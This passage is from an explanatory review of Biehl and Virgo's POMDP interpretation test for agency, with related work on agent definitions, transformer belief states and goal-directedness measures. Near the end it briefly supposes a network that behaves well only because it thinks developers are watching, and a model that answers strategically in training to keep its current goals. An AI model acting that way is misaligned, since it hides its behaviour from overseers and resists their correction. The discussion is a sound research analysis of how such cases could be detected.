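In Biehl and Virgo's defence, their question is whether the internal states can stand for beliefs, and the controller does discard information. It is in the same state after one purchase as after twenty, so its state doesn't record how confident the company should be. But because the controller is deterministic, it passes the test with a copy of itself as the hidden world, so the test accepts this empty interpretation while rejecting the informative one. The test could be repaired by letting each state stand for a range of beliefs and requiring that updating any belief in that range leads into the next state's range. The controller would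 pass that version with three ranges: below about 0.119, from about 0.119 to about 0.472, and above about 0.472.

### Interpreting behaviour alone

The two papers on formalising the intentional stance avoid the problem by ignoring internal states. They represent a system as a *transducer*, which gives a probability for each possible next output and becomes another transducer after each output and input. Two devices with different mechanisms but the same behaviour are the same transducer. If a transducer behaves optimally in a teleo-environment, an observer may attribute that teleo-environment to it as its combined beliefs and goal.

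Sondik's problem fits this framework after a small conversion. The conversion rescales the payoffs to between 0 and 1 and adds a hidden clock that stops with probability 0.1 at each step without affecting the consumers. When the clock stops, success occurs with probability equal to the rescaled payoff at that step. The overall chance of success is then one tenth of the discounted total payoff, so Hansen's controller is optimal here as well.

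Attributed beliefs must still make sense over time. McGregor and colleagues show that if a system is optimal for one teleo-environment, then after an output and an input it is optimal for an updated one. The update follows Bayes' rule but also assumes that success has not yet occurred. Suppose an agent has a 0.9 probability of being in a place where it has already succeeded and where action A would bring a second success. Otherwise it is in a place where it hasn't succeeded yet and needs action B. If it can't tell which, it should choose B, because a second success is worth nothing. Where success can occur only once, as in the converted marketing problem, ordinary Bayesian updating also works.

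An observer can therefore attribute to the controller a belief of 0.6126 after one history and 0.6628 after another, even if its internal state is the same. The later behaviour is also the same, but it is optimal for both beliefs, and the framework doesn't require a choice between them. However, such an attribution reveals little about thinking. McGregor and colleagues note that a person can believe that a jar holds seven biscuits without believing that the square of the number of biscuits is 49. Their framework cannot represent this difference, since both beliefs describe the same state of the world.

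The framework also covers some systems that are too limited to be optimal outright. The observer compares such a system only with others in a chosen class, such as systems with no more memory than it has. The beliefs the observer attributes to the system still update properly if the class is "closed under trajectory splicing". This means that if a system behaves like one member of the class until a particular history occurs, and from then on like another member with the same history, it must belong to the class too. The class of all deterministic systems is closed in this way. Classes with a fixed number of memory states generally aren't, because recognising the history takes extra memory.

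In the standard example, an absent-minded driver on a motorway with endless identical exits wants to take the second exit but cannot remember passing any. A driver who exits with probability p each time succeeds with probability (1 − p)p, so the only optimal memoryless policy is to exit at random with p = 1/2, which succeeds one time in four. However, the attributed beliefs do not update properly. After passing the first exit, a driver with properly updated beliefs would take the next one, but this driver keeps tossing the coin. As a stochastic Moore machine, the driver needs a "continue" state and an "exit" state, with random transitions between them. This is the same machine as the one with states A and B, so even the best memoryless driver fails Biehl and Virgo's test for every POMDP.

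## Other definitions of an agent and the use for AI safety

Biehl and Virgo's test requires a complete description of a machine's inner workings but no information about its surroundings. Other definitions use different evidence, and the same thermostat can count as an agent under one definition but not another.

### Weighing agents against devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two ways of describing a system, using only a record of its inputs and outputs. A "device" description maps inputs directly to outputs. An "agent" description assigns the system a goal and predicts that it will usually take the best action for that goal. The observer starts with equal probability on the two kinds of description, divides each half among many specific devices or goals, and applies Bayes' rule to the record. The result is a probability that the system is an agent, whereas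 Biehl and Virgo's test gives a yes or no for each proposed interpretation.

They tried the method on a triangle that moves around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The candidate goals were the four balloons, and the candidate devices chose each move based on the previous move and the kind of cell in front. The method classified a triangle that ran in circles for 25 steps as almost certainly a device. It gave odds of more than 900 to 1 that a triangle that went straight to the magenta balloon was an agent. Another triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away. It still counted as an agent, because the balloon was so hard to reach that even inefficient pursuit of it explained the moves better than a device did. Under Biehl and Virgo's test, with the real grid as the attributed model, the first wasted step would have ruled out that goal.

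Orseau and colleagues place the thermostat "on the knife edge" because the device and agent descriptions of it are about equally simple. Which description is more probable can then depend on how many goals the observer considers. Suppose the observer starts by giving the two descriptions equal probability. The device description includes the four fixed rules that map the readings "cold" and "hot" to "on" and "off", all equally probable. The agent description includes two equally probable goals, a warm room and a cold one. Once the thermostat has switched the heating on in the cold and off in the heat, only one rule and one goal still fit. The record has probability 1/4 under the device description and 1/2 under the agent description, so the thermostat is an agent with probability 2/3. If there were eight candidate goals and only one fitted, that probability would be 1/3. Watching for longer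 wouldn't change either result, because both descriptions now predict every output with certainty.

In more complicated cases too, whether a system counts as an agent can depend on how the observer weighs the descriptions. If the possible devices include every computer program, weighted by length, then one of them is itself a planner that pursues goals, so the agent description's advantage is limited by the length of that planner. If programs are also penalized for running time but agents are not penalized for planning, everything may look like an agent, and Orseau and colleagues suggest an extra penalty on goals to compensate. Weighing descriptions does deal with empty readings, because a goal made up to fit a system's outputs takes about as long to state as the rule for the outputs and so gives the agent description no advantage.

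### Systems that would have adapted

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object that a record of behaviour doesn't show whether a system achieved a result on purpose or by luck. A rock that happens to fit a pipe perfectly is optimal for blocking the water, but it wouldn't change size if the pipe were wider. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world.

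Kenton and colleagues use evidence from experiments. The observer picks a set of variables, changes how some of them work, and records which others respond. In one example, a mouse on an icy floor goes left or right, and the cheese is on the right 90% of the time. If the experimenter changes this so that the cheese is usually on the left, and the mouse can learn of the change, the mouse changes its rule for choosing a direction. To find out which outcomes the mouse values for their own sake, the experimenter cuts causal links. Once the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops adapting to how slippery the ice is, so its position was only a means to the cheese. They prove that their algorithm identifies decisions and goals correctly under five assumptions. One of these is that agents always act optimally, an idealisation that Biehl and Virgo's definition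 shares.

Suppose someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat still switches the heater on when the room is cold, so Kenton and colleagues do not count the thermostat alone as an agent. But they do count the thermostat together with its creation process, because its designers would probably have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring. The rewiring doesn't change the result of Biehl and Virgo's test, because neither the heater nor the creation process is part of the machine.

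Kenton and colleagues likewise count the reinforcement learning training process as an agent, but generally not the frozen policy it produces. A language model with fixed weights is harder to classify. Humans are agents in their account because people usually change what they do when they learn that their actions have different consequences, and a language model can also do this when it reads that one of its tools now works differently.

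The adaptation criterion was developed for AI safety, and one example of its use concerns a system that recommends content. An earlier proposal was to reward the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, so that it would have no incentive to change those opinions. But if the designers trained that model on past clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations changes the predicted clicks, which in turn changes the system's policy. By this criterion, the system is then influencing its users in a goal-directed way, which the diagram in the earlier proposal did not show.

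The answer still depends on which variables the observer picks, as the team acknowledges in its blog post *Discovering Agents*. A reader objected there that the paper gives no clear way to separate ordinary variables from the mechanisms behind them. The reader also pointed out that people can change their policy after a single event, whereas the method treats policies as fixed within each interaction.

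### The free energy principle

Biehl and Virgo compare their test with work on the free energy principle, the theory behind active inference, that looks for agents in systems of stochastic differential equations. This work starts from the joint dynamics of a system and its surroundings, and derives the attributed model from the real surroundings, so the model cannot differ from them. If someone has disconnected the boiler, the thermostat's model would have to be of a room with a disconnected boiler. Biehl and Virgo's test allows the model to be mistaken but, unlike the free energy literature, does not allow approximate inference.

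### Later uses of the interpretation map

In two papers from 2025, Biehl, Virgo and others use interpretation maps to revisit an old idea in cybernetics, that whatever controls a system must contain a model of it.

Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, start from the principle in control theory that, under suitable assumptions, a controller can cancel a class of disturbances only if it contains a model of whatever causes them. A model here is a coarse copy, in which each state of the modelled system corresponds to one state of the controller, several may share the same one, and the two systems move in step. Baltieri and colleagues prove that every such model between systems without inputs gives rise to a consistent interpretation. For example, suppose a disturbance cycles through phases 0, 1, 2 and 3 while the controller alternates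 between "even" and "odd". Then "even" stands for the belief that the phase is 0 or 2, and one step later "odd" stands for the belief that it is 1 or 3.

This is a limited kind of reasoning, because observations never affect the beliefs. The theorem also applies only to a controller that no longer needs its inputs once it has reached its target. It doesn't cover a thermostat in a draughty room, which has to keep responding to its inputs.

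*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) removes that restriction. The cyberneticists Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby had claimed in 1970 that every good regulator must be a model of what it regulates, but their theorem covered only regulators that were not unnecessarily complex. In the new version, the observer specifies which combinations of agent state and environment state are good. The agent is a good regulator if there is a set of good combinations that the agent and environment never leave once they are in it. The belief attributed to an agent state is the set of environment states paired with it in those combinations. The theorem shows that regulation in this sense is equivalent to having beliefs that update consistently and always imply that the goal is being met.

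For example, suppose a room's temperature is a whole number of degrees, rising by one at each step with the heating on and falling by one with it off. After each change, the sensor reads "cold" below 20 degrees and "hot" otherwise. The goal is to keep the temperature between 19 and 25. A thermostat that starts in state cold at 19 degrees, or in state hot at 20 to 25, will always remain in one of these combinations. State cold therefore stands for the belief that the room is at exactly 19 degrees, and state hot for the belief that it is at 20 to 25.

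When the thermostat heats the room from 19 degrees, a perfect reasoner would conclude that the temperature is now exactly 20. The thermostat instead moves to state hot, which stands for a vaguer belief. Virgo and colleagues' definition permits this because it lets a reasoner forget information. Hansen's three-state controller for the marketing problem failed the 2022 test because that test doesn't allow forgetting.

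Both papers use sets of possibilities instead of probabilities because their starting points, a coarse copy or a set of combinations that the pair never leaves, determine which states can occur together but not how probable each one is. Virgo and colleagues add that sets are simpler than Bayesian priors, and that extending their results to random systems is "not obvious". They also replace the reward function with a set of acceptable states, so the agent has nothing to maximise. Some of the resulting models are trivial. A doorstop, for example, counts as a good regulator with a single belief that never changes.

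### What the test could offer AI safety

Biehl and Virgo do not discuss AI safety, but their definition is relevant to it. The test's two conditions specify precisely what it would mean for a neural network to have beliefs and a goal, apart from anything it writes about them. The conditions also cover false beliefs, which matter for safety. For example, a network might behave well only because it wrongly believes that its developers are watching. A theory that derives the attributed model from the network's real surroundings would have trouble describing this.

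Having to know the full dynamics is less of an obstacle for software than for animals, since developers have the network's weights and code. But an observer who knows the rule for the next state may still be unable to check two equations in an astronomical number of states. The observer also needs an interpretation to check. Biehl and Virgo say that an agent-discovery algorithm based on their approach would take a machine and try to find a POMDP for it, but they do not provide such an algorithm.

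A more basic problem is that the criterion must be met exactly. A network whose updates are slightly off, or that sometimes chooses the second-best action, fails it under the intended interpretation however small the errors are, though a deterministic network still meets it under an empty interpretation.

A further difficulty is that a language model satisfies the belief condition whatever its network computes, as long as the text fits within the model's length limit. Everything in the text remains available to the model, so an observer can treat the whole text so far as the machine's state, and two different histories never lead to the same state. The observer can then choose any initial belief and any model of the world, use Bayes' rule to calculate the belief that should follow each history, and assign that belief to the corresponding state. The condition constrained the counter and the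 thermostat only because different histories can lead those machines to the same state.

### Belief states inside transformers

Interpretability researchers avoid this problem by requiring more than consistency. A simple formula must also be able to extract the beliefs from a network's activations. In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) trained transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, to predict sequences produced by two simple simulated agents that react to each other. An ideal predictor would maintain a Bayesian belief about the hidden state of each agent. Since the researchers had built the agents, they could calculate these beliefs and test whether a linear formula recovered them from the activations. The formula accounted for at least 99.2% of the variation in the beliefs.

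Ehrlich and colleagues then overwrote the network's belief about one agent with a belief taken from a different sequence. This closed about 98% of the gap between the network's predictions and those implied by the new belief, by a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions. The network was therefore using the beliefs, although they could not steer every process they tried in this way.

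These results resemble the belief condition because internal states represent beliefs that change by Bayes' rule. But the evidence comes from fitted formulas and interventions, and the match is approximate. The researchers knew the right hidden states in advance, which nobody does for a commercial model, and the networks only made predictions, so there was no goal to find. Ehrlich and colleagues also prove that one can describe *any* joint sequence as the product of two interacting agents. The existence of such a description is therefore not evidence of agents, as with the empty readings of Biehl and Virgo's test.

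*Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) reports that the final layer's activations matched the calculated beliefs, but those at an intermediate stage formed a markedly different pattern. So anyone applying an interpretation map to a transformer would have to decide which activations count as its state.

In *AI in a vat*, Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025) use related mathematics, including POMDPs, to build simulated worlds for testing AI agents before release. Many worlds can produce exactly the same relation between an agent's actions and what it observes. Rosas and colleagues show that none of these worlds is best for every purpose, because saving memory can make a world harder to interpret. These equivalent worlds are another source of ambiguity for Biehl and Virgo's test, since the observer may be able to choose among several hidden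 worlds that the agent could not tell apart.

### Measuring goals in practice

Work on goals relies more heavily on behaviour. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) compares a model's performance on a task with what it could have achieved by making full use of its abilities. A score of 1 means full use, and 0 means performance no better than random. For example, one ability is measuring blocks to build a tower. A model that measures badly will not build the best tower, but it can still score 1 if it makes the best use of its measurements. The measure is therefore much less strict than a test of exact optimality. However, because the researchers assign the task, the score measures how fully a model pursues a given goal, not what other goals it may have.

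A compendium of criteria, *Defining AI Agents* (2026), describes a protocol by Chiappetta and Mahari that assesses whether a system keeps a stable goal when its instructions are ambiguous or someone tries to redirect it. The protocol assigns levels that are meant as thresholds for managing risk.

But good behaviour is weak evidence of good goals. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that a capable system with the wrong goals may behave well because doing so serves those goals, and it examines internal representations as well as behaviour. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) finds problems with both kinds of evidence and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. This conclusion fits Biehl and Virgo's theory, in which the goal is part of an interpretation the observer supplies.

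Claims about the goals of current models rest mainly on what the models write and do. Suppose a model in training writes, unprompted, that it should answer in a certain way so that later versions keep its present goals, and then answers that way. A researcher may conclude that it wants to preserve those goals. To support this conclusion with Biehl and Virgo's test, the researcher would have to propose a POMDP (whose hidden states record, for example, whether the model is in training) and an interpretation map, then check both conditions in every internal state. Studying what the model writes and does is much easier, and researchers can do it now.

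### Reception on LessWrong

The paper attracted little attention on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI safety. In November 2022 a user called the gears to ascension (2022), in *[paper link] Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, shared the abstract and described the work as a promising refinement of *Discovering Agents*. The post has 13 points and two comments. In one, Shmi asked whether the approach makes testable predictions, such as whether worms or a phone's navigation app are agents. In the other, the original poster left a note to work out an answer and reply.

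To apply the criterion to a worm, the observer would need a complete description of its internal dynamics. A deterministic navigation app passes under the empty reading, so a more informative check would fix a POMDP in advance, perhaps with traffic as the hidden state and travel time as the cost. The app would then fail if any shortcut in its calculations led to a slightly slower route. The observer couldn't use a pass to predict new behaviour in either case, because running the test already requires knowing the system's dynamics. The observer could use an interpretation to make predictions only if they worked it out from part of the dynamics and used it to guess the rest.
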